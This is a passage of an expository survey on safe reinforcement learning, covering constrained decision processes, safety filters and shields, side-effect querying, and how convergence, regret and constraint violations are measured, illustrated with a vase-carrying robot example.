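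The ban also removes the linear program, because a mixture of two deterministic policies' occupancy measures usually belongs to a random policy. Szepesvári proves that checking feasibility among deterministic policies is NP-hard by showing that a fast method for it would also solve a famous hard problem. That problem asks whether a traveller can follow one-way roads through $N$ towns, visit each town exactly once and return home. Such a tour is called a Hamiltonian cycle. The proof turns the map into a decision process:

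1. Each town is a state, and each road out of it is an action. A deterministic policy picks one road out of every town, so the traveller always ends up going round some loop.
2. The traveller earns 1 on each departure from home and nothing elsewhere. The discount factor is 1/2.
3. If the loop returns home every $m$ steps, the total is $1 + \gamma^m + \gamma^{2m} + \dots = 1/(1-\gamma^m)$. If the traveller never returns, the total is 1.
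4. Two constraints require the total to be at least and at most $1/(1-\gamma^N)$, so the loop must take exactly $N$ steps.
5. The traveller cannot pass through another town twice before getting home, because the policy would choose the same road again and the traveller would never get back. A loop of $N$ steps therefore visits all $N$ towns once.

With four towns, the required total is 16/15, or about 1.07. A loop through three towns gives about 1.14 and a loop through two gives about 1.33, so neither meets both limits. A random policy can meet them without making a tour. If a two-town loop and a route that never returns both exist, choosing the loop one time in five and the route otherwise gives an average of exactly 16/15. This is why the feasibility check is easy when the policy may be random, and why its result can't then be used to tell whether a tour exists.

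The construction uses two constraints. With one budget, it is easy to check whether any deterministic policy meets it, because a lowest-cost policy can always be deterministic. Finding the best deterministic policy within that budget is still hard. If we keep the requirement that the total be at least $1/(1-\gamma^N)$ and minimize the total, the minimum equals this bound only if a tour exists.

Continuous problems can be easier in this respect. Rozada, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs*, prove that the gap is zero for deterministic policies under two conditions:

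- Neither the starting distribution nor any transition gives positive probability to a single exact state. They call such a process non-atomic.
- Some deterministic policy is strictly feasible.

The first condition means that the environment supplies the randomness that a deterministic policy lacks. Suppose the two-route robot starts each run at a random point along a one-metre line. A deterministic policy can take the shortcut from the leftmost 25 centimetres and the detour from everywhere else. It then breaks the vase on a quarter of runs and earns 8.5 on average.

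The proof works with the pairs of reward and cost that policies can attain, because it cannot mix occupancy measures. Results by Feinberg and Alexey Piunovskiy imply that, in a non-atomic process, deterministic policies attain exactly the same pairs as random ones, and that these pairs form a convex set. Rozada and colleagues consider non-atomicity a mild condition because physical systems usually have some continuous noise. This is reasonable for a drone in the wind, but not for a program that works with files or emails, where states are discrete. The rule also only partly answers the complaint that random decisions are hard to explain. An investigator could reproduce the robot's choice from its starting point, but the explanation for a broken vase would still be that the robot started 24 centimetres from the wall instead of 26.

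### Policies a neural network can represent

A network with a fixed number of parameters can represent only some policies, and the best safe policy may not be one of them. Many networks compute action probabilities with the softmax function, which gives every action a probability above zero, so their policies cannot be fully deterministic. Ying and colleagues note that such policies can still come arbitrarily close to any policy that depends only on the present state. In the two-action version of the robot example from the first section, $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$ equals 0.25 at $\theta \approx -1.1$, so the network can represent the best safe policy. If the budget is 0, however, no value of $\theta$ is feasible, because $p$ is always positive, even though the detour is perfectly safe.

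Networks for continuous actions, such as steering angles, have the opposite problem. Paternain and colleagues acknowledge that the usual network outputs only the mean of a distribution, and in some cases its variance. If the shortcut is to the left and the detour to the right, choosing randomly between them requires a distribution with two separate peaks. A bell curve has only one, so a robot that used it to cover both routes would often steer into whatever stands between them. The robot may do best to take the detour every time and give up the half point.

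For more flexible networks, Paternain and colleagues bound the loss. They suppose that the network can imitate every policy so closely that, in each state, the differences in action probabilities add up to at most $\varepsilon$. Let $B$ be the largest size of any reward or cost in one step. The argument can be put in three steps:

1. A slightly wrong action can lead to a different state, so errors accumulate over a run. Altogether, they change the occupancy measure by at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$.
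2. The imitation may cost more than the original. To leave room for this, one tightens the budget by the most that the errors could add and takes the best policy for the tighter budget. The network's imitation of that policy then meets the original budget.
3. The tightening gives up at most the multiplier times the size of the tightening, and the imitation itself may lose some reward.

If one measures reward and cost as discounted averages per step, which are the usual sums multiplied by $1-\gamma$, the total loss is at most

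$$(1 + \lambda)\, \frac{B\,\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

where $\lambda$ is the multiplier for the tightened budget. The published theorem states this bound for the sums themselves, but the result on occupancy measures supports it only for the averages, and a simple case shows the difference. Suppose a robot earns 1 for every step on which it holds a vase and nothing once it has dropped it. At $\gamma = 0.99$, holding on forever is worth 100. If the network cannot bring the chance of letting go below 1 in 1,000 per step, then $\varepsilon$ is 0.002 and its best policy is worth about 91. There is no budget here, so $\lambda = 0$. The average falls by 0.09, which is within the bound of 0.2, but the sum falls by 9. For the sums, one has to divide the bound by $1-\gamma$ again, which gives 20.

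Either way, the loss shrinks in proportion to $\varepsilon$, so a larger network can in principle make it arbitrarily small. The loss also grows with the multiplier, so a poor imitation does the most harm where the budget is tight. A longer horizon increases it too, because errors have more time to accumulate.

Paternain and colleagues illustrate the effect in a gridworld with two bridges. The agent earns 10 for reaching the goal and loses 1 for each step elsewhere. The shortest path crosses an unsafe bridge, which the agent must avoid with 99% probability. When they computed the best response to each multiplier exactly, the gap effectively vanished. They then grouped neighbouring cells into blocks and made the agent follow the same rule throughout each block. Larger blocks produced a larger gap, and with very large blocks the agent could not learn a successful policy. This supports the direction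 of the theorem, but merging cells in a table restricts a policy in a much simpler way than a real network does, and nobody knows how to measure $\varepsilon$ for a real network.

### When the agent does not know all the limits

So far the designer has known what counts as a side effect. In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018) consider an agent that has only part of this information. They describe each state by its features, such as the position of a box or the cleanliness of a carpet, and sort the features into three groups. The agent knows that it may change the free features and must not change the locked ones, but it does not know whether it may change the unknown ones.

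A safely optimal policy has the highest task reward among policies that never change a locked or unknown feature. The agent can find it with the linear program above by replacing the budget with the constraint $\nu(s,a) = 0$ for every state in which such a feature differs from its initial value. Because this constraint forbids those changes outright, the two-route robot would take the detour unless it knew it was allowed to break the vase.

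In the running example, a robot has to turn off a switch on the far side of a room. The quickest path dirties a carpet. The others go through a second door, which the robot has to open, and two of them also require moving a box. The robot doesn't know whether it may do any of this, so it has no safe way to reach the switch. It could stay where it is, but that doesn't help the user.

The robot can ask the user, but asking about every object would soon become annoying. Zhang and colleagues first discard the features that the robot would have no use for changing, whatever the user answered. Their algorithm starts by assuming that every unknown feature is free to change and finds the best path, which crosses the carpet, so the carpet goes on a list of relevant features. It then treats the carpet as off limits and finds the next best path, which adds a box and a door to the list. It continues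 until no new features appear. The final list contains the carpet, two boxes and one door, and leaves out a third box and another door because no best path would change them. In the worst case, the work doubles with each relevant feature, but in this example the algorithm could skip 11 of the 16 possible combinations.

If the robot already has a safe policy and can ask about only a few features, it chooses the question with the smallest maximum regret. Suppose the two-route robot knows that the detour is safe, and a third route through the kitchen would earn a reward of 9.5 but dirty a carpet. The robot can ask about either the vase or the carpet.

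- If it asks about the vase, the worst case is that the vase is locked and the carpet is free. It then earns 8 when the other question would have led to 9.5, a regret of 1.5.
- If it asks about the carpet, the worst case is that the carpet is locked and the vase is free. It then earns 8 instead of 10, a regret of 2.

So the robot should ask about the vase. This rule doesn't require knowing how likely each answer is, but it can favour a question that the user will almost certainly answer with no. In 1,500 random trials on a six-by-six grid with ten carpets, the researchers' algorithm always found a question with the smallest maximum regret. A faster greedy method did nearly as well when the robot could ask about few features or almost all of them, but it did worse in between.

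*Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020), a later paper by the same researchers, deals with a robot that starts without any safe policy that reaches the goal. The robot asks about one feature at a time until it either finds a safe policy or proves that none exists. It has found one when some useful path would change only free features, and has proved that none exists when every useful path would change at least one locked feature.

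In one of their examples, two paths share an unknown feature, a door, and each path also has its own carpet. The door is free with probability 0.5 and each carpet with probability 0.6. A robot that starts with the feature most likely to be free asks about a carpet and needs 2.24 questions on average. Starting with the door takes 1.7 on average, because a locked door rules out both paths at once. The researchers call the door an irreducible infeasible set, a group of features that rules out every safe policy if all of them are locked, but not if any one of them is free. The two carpets together form another. The researchers' method picks the question expected to make the most progress towards both possible proofs. In their simulations, it asked almost as few questions as the best possible strategy, which took about 41 seconds to compute each question with 14 carpets.

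If the robot proves that no safe policy exists, the user can give up the task or lift a restriction. The user can also change the surroundings, which Saisubramanian and colleagues call environment shaping.

The approach depends on the robot having the right list of features, since the robot cannot ask about a harm that its model leaves out. The approach also uses the starting state as its baseline, so if a person moved a locked box halfway through a run, every later state would count as unsafe. Zhang and colleagues avoid this case by assuming that features stay the same unless the robot changes them.

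## Prohibitions enforced by a safety filter

Zhang and colleagues' robot plans with a complete model, so it can rule out forbidden changes before it moves. A robot that learns by trial and error will try forbidden actions unless a safety filter checks each action and replaces the unsafe ones. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that such a filter need not interfere with learning or lower the agent's final task reward, as long as it blocks only unsafe actions and the agent is compared with the best safe policy. Researchers have often assumed that a filter does both.

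### Safe states and the perfect filter

The designer starts with a set of failure states $\mathcal{F}$, such as those in which the vase is broken. The agent must never enter it:

$$\Pr\big(s_t \notin \mathcal{F} \text{ for every } t\big) = 1$$

Checking only whether the next state is a failure is not enough. A robot that is sliding towards the vase has not broken it yet, but may no longer be able to stop. The filter therefore uses a smaller set, $\Omega^*$, which is the largest set of non-failure states in which some policy can keep the agent forever, whatever chance events occur. An action is safe if every state it could lead to is in this set:

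$$\mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s) = \{a : \text{every possible next state is in } \Omega^*\}$$

A perfect filter $\phi$ turns each proposed action $a$ into the action $\phi(s,a)$ that the agent carries out. It has two properties:

- $\phi(s,a)$ is always a safe action;
- if $a$ is already safe, then $\phi(s,a) = a$.

The second property makes the filter the least restrictive one possible.

Suppose the two-route robot now makes one delivery after another, and it can take the shortcut only at a sprint.

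| State | Action | Task reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vase standing | Detour | 8 | Vase standing |
| Vase standing | Stand idle | 0 | Vase standing |
| Vase standing | Sprint | 10 | Skidding |
| Skidding | Any | 10 | Vase broken |
| Vase broken | Sprint | 10 | Vase broken |

Only the broken vase is a failure, but every action in the skidding state leads to it, so $\Omega^*$ contains only the first state. The safe actions there are the detour and standing idle. A filter that checked only the next state would allow the sprint, which leads to the skidding state, where no action is safe. With a discount factor of 0.9, the best safe policy always takes the detour and earns $8/(1-0.9) = 80$.

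### The separation theorem

Oh and colleagues treat the filter as part of the environment. The agent proposes an action, the environment carries out the filtered one, and the agent receives the reward for what was carried out. Their theorem about this filtered problem has three parts:

1. Training is safe throughout. Whatever the learning algorithm proposes, the agent never leaves $\Omega^*$.
2. Convergence guarantees carry over. An algorithm that converges on ordinary decision processes with bounded rewards also converges on the filtered problem.
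3. If a policy comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible reward in the filtered problem, then the same policy, run through the same filter, is safe and within $\varepsilon$ of the best safe policy.

The first part follows because every run starts in $\Omega^*$ and every filtered action keeps the agent there. The second follows because the filter never changes, so the filtered problem is an ordinary decision process. The algorithm's conditions, such as trying actions often enough, still have to hold in the filtered problem.

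The third part compares two ways of looking one step ahead. Let $V(s)$ be an estimate of the most the agent can earn from state $s$ onwards. Then

$$\max_{a}\Big[r\big(s,\phi(s,a)\big) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\,V(s')\Big] = \max_{a \in \mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s)}\Big[r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\,V(s')\Big]$$

The left side covers every proposal and the right side covers only safe actions. They are equal because the filter outputs only safe actions, and the agent can obtain any safe action by proposing it. The true optimal value is the only function that this calculation leaves unchanged, because each round shrinks the largest difference between any two estimates by at least the factor $\gamma$. The best attainable reward is therefore the same in both problems. A policy also earns as much in the filtered problem as its filtered actions earn in the real environment, so its shortfall $\varepsilon$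 does not change.

The robot's equation is $V = \max(8, 0) + 0.9V$, which gives 80 whether the filter replaces the sprint with the detour or with standing idle. But if the filter substitutes the detour, proposing to sprint earns as much as proposing the detour, so a policy that always proposes to sprint is optimal in the filtered problem. That policy will break the vase within two steps if anyone removes the filter, which is why the theorem requires the same filter after training.

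*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) examines a related problem, which it calls action aliasing, in filters that replace an unsafe action with the nearest safe one. Suppose a car may turn its wheels by at most 10 degrees near an obstacle. The filter changes proposals of 11 and 40 degrees to 10, so both earn the same reward and the agent cannot tell that 11 was closer to the limit. Action aliasing does not lower the best attainable reward, but it can remove part of the gradient that training follows.

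Whether enforcing safety reduces reward depends on the comparison. Oh and colleagues conclude that they have resolved a misconception that "enforcing safety inevitably limits the agent's attainable performance". They compare against the best policy that never violates safety, and a perfect filter loses no reward by that standard. Compared with the unconstrained optimum, which sprints on every delivery and earns $10/(1-0.9) = 100$, the robot gives up 20 points to keep the vase intact, and no filter can recover them.

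### What the theorem assumes

The theorem requires $\Omega^*$ to contain at least one state. This assumption is stronger than it looks, because an action with any chance of eventual failure counts as unsafe. As with any prohibition, if the detour carried even a tiny risk, the robot would have to stand idle, and if standing idle were also risky, no perfect filter would exist. Oh and colleagues consider disturbances that are unknown but bounded, such as a gust of wind below some maximum speed. Engineers often model noise with a bell curve instead, which gives a push of any strength some probability. Under that model, $\Omega^*$ would be empty if a strong enough push could always knock the robot into the vase.

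In *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023) similarly consider an all-or-nothing safe set "too conservative and impractical". In environments with chance events, even the safest policy may fail with some probability from much of the state space. Their method estimates the probability of a future violation. Where the agent can remain safe, it maximises reward without violations, and elsewhere it minimises accumulated violations and returns to safety if it can.

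This also helps an agent that starts outside $\Omega^*$. Oh and colleagues assume that every training run begins in $\Omega^*$, and they prove that no policy based on the current state can guarantee safety from any other state. The filter therefore can't guarantee the safety of a robot that is already skidding when someone switches it on.

Only the third part of the theorem depends on the assumption that the filter is least restrictive. Suppose the robot could also take a longer detour, which earns 6, and a cautious filter blocks the ordinary detour because it passes close to the vase. Training is still safe and still converges, but the best policy behind this filter earns 60 instead of 80. If the filter allows only standing idle, the robot earns nothing. A filter that is too permissive is worse, because training is then no longer guaranteed to be safe.

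Finding the exact safe set is feasible only in small problems. Oh and colleagues put the limit of the standard method, dynamic programming, at about six continuous dimensions. In their experiments, the agent receives 40 or 72 measurements at each step, so they trained neural networks to approximate the safe set.

The designer also has to define failure before training, as a formula that is negative exactly in the failure states. For a driving robot this is easy, since the formula can be the distance to the nearest obstacle minus a small clearance. The designer can then reuse the filter for any number of tasks, but only while the failure states and the environment's response to actions stay the same.

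### Tests on a simulated car

The experiments used Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated robots and tasks. A small car with two driven wheels did one of two tasks inside a square wall. In Goal, it earned reward for approaching and reaching a fixed target without touching four pillars. In Circle, it earned reward for driving fast along a circle. Crossing the wall or hitting a pillar counted as a violation.

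Oh and colleagues trained a separate safety policy to avoid collisions, then built two filters around it. The value-based filter uses a network's estimate of how safe the situation is and lets the safety policy take over when the estimate is too low. The rollout-based filter simulates the proposed action, followed by up to 100 steps of the safety policy, and allows the action only if the simulated car nearly stops without a collision. A stopped car is safe here because nothing else moves, unlike on a motorway.

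With each filter in place, the car learned the task using soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm. One baseline was SAC without a filter, where any violation ended the run. The other was constrained policy optimization (CPO), which aims to keep expected cost within a budget. Each method was trained five times, for 100,000 steps on Goal and 150,000 on Circle.

Agents with the rollout filter had no violations in any run. Those with the value filter had some, but fewer than either baseline. CPO had the most on Goal, and unfiltered SAC had the most on Circle. On Goal, both filtered agents earned about as much reward as unfiltered SAC, while CPO earned much less in the same number of steps and caught up only with longer training. On Circle, the agent with the rollout filter learned fastest and earned clearly more reward than the others, even after CPO had trained to convergence. Oh and colleagues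 suggest that the filter kept the car from spending its training crashing into the wall.

These results support the claim about safety better than the claim about reward. The count of zero violations covers only the task training. The safety policy had already trained for two million steps, 20 times as many as the Goal task used, in a simulator where crashes do no damage. The rollout filter is provably safe on these tasks. However, it blocks any action after which its learned safety policy cannot stop the car in time, even if a better policy could, so it is not known to be the least restrictive filter, and the third part of the theorem does not strictly apply.

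The unfiltered agent also had a reason to avoid collisions, because a violation ended the run and all further reward, so this baseline is not the unconstrained optimum either. The tasks probably require the agent to give up little reward for safety, since the circle lies inside the wall and the shortest path to the target often misses the pillars. A harder test would let the car cross the wall and give it more reward for doing so.

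### Filters that allow some risk

When zero risk is impossible or too restrictive, the designer can permit a small probability of failure. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025) do this in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* with a shield, which limits the agent's available actions. They require the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state to be at most $p$.

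The shield adds a number to every state, the safety level, which is the largest probability of failure still permitted from there. The agent starts with level $p$. At each step it chooses an action, or a lottery between actions, and also a safety level for each state it might reach next. These choices must satisfy two conditions:

- the average of the next levels, weighted by the probability of each next state, is at most the current level;
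- no next level is below the smallest failure probability that any policy could achieve from that state.

Suppose the robot has a level of 1% and an action leads to the kitchen or the hall with equal probability. If the hall allows perfectly safe behaviour, the robot could set a level of 2% for the kitchen and 0% for the hall. It can then use its risk allowance where it gains the most reward. In the single-delivery version of the robot example, a level of 0.25 allows exactly the lottery that takes the shortcut a quarter of the time.

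Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy used with the shield is safe if it depends only on the state and its safety level. The best of these policies is also the best safe policy overall if the minimum failure probabilities are exact. If the probabilities are close upper estimates, the reward approaches the optimum, provided the problem is strictly feasible. The proof covers finite problems in which the designer knows the part of the environment's behaviour that affects safety.

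At $p = 0$, this already gives much of what Oh and colleagues describe as the first result of its kind. *Assured RL* (2020) had also separated a policy's value into a part that indicates whether the policy is safe and a part that measures its reward. The newer theorem's main addition seems to be coverage of continuous states and actions.

In tests on small games, the shielded agents stayed within the permitted risk, set between 0.1% and 5%, both during and after training. They also earned more reward than CPO and a method based on Lagrange multipliers. The largest game, a version of Pacman, had more than 100,000 states even after the researchers left the coins out of the safety calculation. In most games, the shielded agents learned slightly more slowly than agents trained with no safety requirement. They learned much more slowly in two games where the direct route led through lava.

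A shield or filter can also be temporary. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021) train an agent to remain safe after they remove the protection. Their method needs a backup policy that is safe from the starting state, even if it earns little reward. When the agent proposes an action that is too dangerous compared with the backup policy's, the backup policy takes over, and the learning algorithm treats the run as having ended with a reward of −1. The sprinting robot would therefore learn to propose the detour, whereas under a perfect filter it might keep proposing to sprint.

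Their guarantee also puts a number on excessive caution. Let $P_G(\pi^*)$ be the probability, weighted towards early steps, that the best safe policy $\pi^*$ would trigger an intervention. If the learned policy $\hat\pi$ is within $\varepsilon$ of optimal in the penalised problem, then

$$J_r(\pi^*) - J_r(\hat\pi) \le \frac{2}{1-\gamma}\, P_G(\pi^*) + \varepsilon$$

Suppose rewards are between 0 and 1 per step and $\gamma = 0.99$. If the best safe policy would trigger an intervention with probability 1%, the loss due to the filter's caution is at most 2 points. At 50%, the bound is 100, which is the most any policy could earn, so it gives no guarantee. If the intervention rule meets the theorem's conditions, the learned policy's probability of failure is at most $\varepsilon$ higher than the backup policy's.

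One experiment shows why those conditions matter. A simulated running robot had to keep part of its body within a range of heights. A rule based on the predicted height after the next action prevented every violation during training, but the policy was consistently unsafe once the rule was removed. The researchers suspect the rule blocked every available action in some states, so the agent could not learn to avoid interventions. Rules based on planning several steps ahead produced policies that remained safe without the rules.

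### Side effects as failure states

Breaking a vase fits this framework well because it is easy to describe and either happens or doesn't. Most side effects are harder to fit. A filter does not protect against harms missing from its list. If the list contains only the vase, the best policy behind a perfect filter may still scratch every floor in the house. Amodei and colleagues doubted that anyone could make such a list complete.

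A general impact measure could replace the list, with any score above some limit counting as a failure. In the earlier example where the recipient keeps the box, relative reachability gave the detour a deviation of 0.5 and the shortcut 0.75. A limit of 0.6 would make the filter block the shortcut and allow the detour, while a limit of 0.4 would make it block both routes and prevent the delivery. The limit also introduces a new problem, because the agent has no reason to avoid harm that scores just below it.

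Harm that accumulates is easier to handle. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) limits the total damage in every run by adding the remaining allowance to the state. If a robot may scuff the floor three times, the state records how many scuffs are left, and at zero the filter blocks any action that might cause another. This method can account for how much damage is done, but the designer still needs a reliable way to measure damage and a limit that the agent can be certain to meet.

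Filters therefore seem best suited to a short list of severe, recognisable harms. A designer can limit other harms with a budget on expected cost, because the filtered problem is still an ordinary decision process and a cost can be added to it. In the candle example, a filter against fires would block the kitchen route that the budget alone allowed, and a budget of 0.25 vases would then lead to the same lottery as before.

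## How convergence to a safe and optimal policy is judged

A perfect filter keeps the vase intact from the first action. With a budget on expected cost, training usually starts with a policy that exceeds the budget or earns far too little reward, and improves it step by step. Judging the result requires measuring how far the policy is from the best safe policy in both reward and cost.

### The optimality gap and the constraint violation

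The optimality gap is the amount by which a policy's reward falls short of the best safe policy's. The constraint violation is the amount by which its cost exceeds the budget:

$$\text{gap}(\pi) = J_r^*(d) - J_r(\pi), \qquad \text{violation}(\pi) = \max\big(0,\; J_c(\pi) - d\big)$$

With several budgets, each has its own violation, and all of them must vanish along with the gap. For the two-route robot with a budget of 0.25, the numbers are:

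| Policy | Task reward | Cost | Optimality gap | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always shortcut | 10 | 1 | −1.5 | 0.75 |
| Shortcut 85%, idle 15% | 8.5 | 0.85 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Shortcut 25%, detour 75% | 8.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Always detour | 8 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Always idle | 0 | 0 | 8.5 | 0 |

No feasible policy earns more than the best safe policy, so a negative gap indicates that the policy is over budget. Both measures are needed, because ranking by the gap alone would put the vase-breaking robot first, and looking only at the violation would not distinguish the idle robot from the best one.

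The Lagrange multiplier $\lambda^*$ connects the two errors. By the inequality behind the zero duality gap, a policy's reward can exceed that of the best safe policy by at most $\lambda^*$ times the policy's violation. For the robot that always takes the shortcut, this limit is $2 \times 0.75 = 1.5$, which is exactly its surplus. In a problem with a multiplier of 50, a violation of 0.01 could account for half a point of reward, so even under a tolerance that sounds strict, the reward may overstate how good the policy is.

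Most theorems allow a small tolerance $\varepsilon$ on both errors. Bai, Bedi and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach*, object that a policy that uses this tolerance still breaks the constraint, which could be catastrophic in a power grid or a self-driving car. They therefore train on a slightly tighter budget. If the robot's training ends within 0.01 of the budget it was given, the designer can set the budget to 0.24 instead of 0.25 and lose 0.02 points of reward. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) loosens the budget to analyse approximate feasibility, which allows small violations, and tightens it to analyse strict feasibility, which allows none. Tightening works only if some policy can stay strictly below the original budget, so it doesn't help when that budget is zero.

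### Averages, mixtures and the last policy

Training produces a sequence of policies $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_K$, called iterates. Many convergence theorems concern their averages:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} J_r(\pi_k) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} J_c(\pi_k)$$

A mixture policy picks one of the saved iterates at random before each run and follows it to the end. Its expected reward and cost are exactly these averages, so a guarantee for the averages also holds for the mixture, but it may not hold for any single iterate.

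Suppose the robot's training repeats a cycle of four policies, one that always takes the shortcut followed by three that always take the detour. The average cost is 0.25 and the average reward is 8.5, so the average has no error in either reward or cost. Yet none of the four is the best safe policy, because the shortcut policy exceeds the budget by 0.75 and each detour policy has a reward 0.5 too low. If the budget were 0.5, training could alternate between the two policies and meet the budget on average, although half of the saved policies would be unsafe.

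We can merge the iterates into a single policy by averaging their occupancy measures and then dividing, as in the linear program. Bai and colleagues' algorithm returns this kind of average. Averaging a network's parameters does not have the same effect. If the robot's parameter $\theta$ is 6 in the shortcut round and −6 in the other three, the average is −3, and the resulting policy takes the shortcut about 5% of the time instead of 25%.

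Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, object to mixtures because they require storing every iterate and meet the constraint only on average over the random draw. How much the second objection matters depends on how often a policy is drawn. If the robot draws a policy before every delivery, it behaves exactly like the lottery. If a manufacturer draws once for each robot it sells, about a quarter of its customers get a robot that breaks a vase on every delivery.

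In practice, people usually keep the last iterate. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, define last-iterate convergence to mean that the current policy's gap and its violation of every constraint both tend to zero as training continues. The cycling robot does not converge in this sense however long it trains, and stopping one round later can mean keeping a policy that always breaks the vase instead of a harmless one.

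Lu and colleagues show the same failure in a problem almost identical to the robot's. One action earns a reward of 1, the other earns 1 on a safety score, and the safety score must average at least 0.7. The best policy takes the first action 30% of the time. Over 1,000 rounds, a standard method that updates the policy and the multiplier in turn kept oscillating around this policy, while their own method converged to it.

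### Regret with and without cancellation

If the agent learns in the real environment, the iterates before the last one matter too, because the agent acts on them. Regret adds up the errors over $K$ rounds, in each of which the agent carries out its current policy once. Müller and colleagues distinguish two versions. For cost, they are

$$\text{weak: } \sum_{k=1}^{K} \big(J_c(\pi_k) - d\big) \qquad\qquad \text{strong: } \sum_{k=1}^{K} \max\big(0,\; J_c(\pi_k) - d\big)$$

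and the two versions for reward use the optimality gap in the same way. In the weak version, a round below the budget cancels a round above it. Over 1,000 rounds, the cycling robot has a weak regret of zero for both reward and cost. Its strong regret is $250 \times 0.75 = 187.5$ for cost and $750 \times 0.5 = 375$ for reward, and both double if training lasts twice as long.

A good algorithm's regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the average error per round shrinks towards zero. For strong regret, but not weak regret, this also limits the number of bad rounds. Each round that exceeds the budget by at least 0.1 adds at least 0.1 to strong regret, so if strong regret is 100 after 10,000 rounds, at most 1,000 of those rounds exceeded the budget by that much.

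Müller and colleagues prove a bound on strong regret that grows as $K^{0.93}$, barely slower than the number of rounds $K$. If we ignore constants, the bound allows a total of about 380,000 after a million rounds, enough for every round to exceed the budget by 0.1. *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (2024) improves the growth to $\sqrt{K}$. By the same rough calculation, at most 1% of the million rounds could then exceed the budget by that much.

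Müller and colleagues' simulations suggest that cancellation is a practical problem. They generated a small random environment with five states, five actions and five steps per run. They made actions with high reward tend to score badly on safety, because random rewards and constraints rarely conflict and a constraint that is easy to meet would not have tested the algorithms. They compared a standard algorithm with their own, averaging over five training runs. The standard one did better on weak regret but kept violating the constraint throughout training, while the swings in their own algorithm died down. The standard algorithm's weak regret for reward could even be negative, because its policies were on average unsafe and earned more reward than the best safe policy.

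Under strong regret, different policies cannot offset each other's violations, but runs of the same policy can. Over 1,000 rounds, the cycling robot breaks 250 vases. A robot that always uses the best safe policy also breaks about 250, yet its strong regret is zero. Müller and colleagues rightly argue that an overly careful drive does not make up for an earlier crash into a wall, but a budget on expected cost already allows this kind of compensation.

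These measures also separate safety after training from safety during it. If the agent learns in a simulator, broken vases do no harm and only the policy deployed afterwards matters, so last-iterate convergence is the right standard. If it learns in somebody's house, strong regret is more relevant. But Müller and colleagues point out that, without further assumptions, the agent cannot be safe in every round, because it cannot know that an action is unsafe until it has tried it.

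### When nobody knows the best safe policy

In a gridworld, researchers can compute the best safe policy and therefore the gap. In larger environments they usually cannot, but they can still discard the agents that exceed the budget and rank the rest by reward. This ranking shows which agent is better but not how much reward all of them have missed. Lu and colleagues choose each algorithm's settings in a similar way, taking the smallest gap among those whose final policy exceeds the limit by no more than 0.001.

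Outside small models, cost is an estimate too. If a robot breaks the vase on 30% of runs, it will still appear to meet a 25% budget in about one in six tests of 100 runs. If a researcher tests ten saved policies like this one, there is about an 83% chance that at least one will pass. The researcher should therefore test the chosen policy on a new set of runs before reporting its cost.

Learning curves, which plot reward and cost against training time, show whether a policy has settled and how much harm it did during training. However, smoothing the curves can hide swings in reward and cost. For example, averaging the cycling robot's results over every four rounds gives flat lines at a reward of 8.5 and a cost of 0.25. Müller and colleagues make the swings visible by plotting the values of the individual policies.

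A single budget is also a weak test. A robot that always takes the detour stays within every budget, but its gap grows from 0 at a budget of 0 to 0.5 at 0.25 and 2 at 1. A researcher who tested only the strictest budget would conclude that the robot had found the optimum. Testing several budgets shows whether the agent uses the cost it is allowed.

Training also depends on random numbers, which set the initial network and the agent's early choices, so researchers repeat it with different seeds. Averaging over seeds again lets good and bad results cancel out. Suppose four of five trained robots always take the detour and one always takes the shortcut. Their mean cost is 0.2, within the budget, and their mean reward is 8.4, only 0.1 below the best safe policy, but one of the five breaks the vase every time. It is better to report how many agents meet the budget. Even five out of five is not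 strong evidence, since a method that fails in 45% of training runs would still succeed five times in a row about 5% of the time.

In *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Song and colleagues (2026) report that their agents met a separate budget in each of six settings. In several settings of the HASARD benchmark, the agents also earned more reward than a human baseline at a lower cost. Testing against different budgets is more informative than a single test. But the reported costs are averages, and beating a human doesn't show how close an agent is to the best safe policy.

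### Tests that training does not see

An agent may also learn to be safe only in the places where it trained. Wainwright and Eckersley call this "safety by overfitting", so in SafeLife they train agents on levels that a program generates and test them on 100 fixed levels of each type. The same program can produce similar levels for training, so the test covers new layouts but not a new kind of world. An agent must finish at least half of its task before it may leave a test level, so it can complete the level without doing the parts of the task that would require damage.

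The side-effect measure also plays no part in training. At the end of a run, the simulator continues for 1,000 steps and records how often each kind of cell occupies each position. It does the same for a copy of the level in which the agent never acted. The score is the amount of change needed to turn one record into the other, with moving a cell a short way counting for less than creating or destroying one. In levels with random patterns, two copies that no agent has touched still differ by about 10% of the number of random cells, so even a perfectly careful agent would not score zero.

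Wainwright and Eckersley would count it as cheating to penalize an agent during training specifically for damaging the green cells that the test measures. The agent is supposed to learn a general caution that happens to protect them. The optimality gap and the violation both use the same cost as training, while this kind of test checks whether the designer's cost leaves something out. For a robot trained on a budget for broken vases, the test could be a held-out count of floor scuffs.

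### Side effects that task verifiers accept

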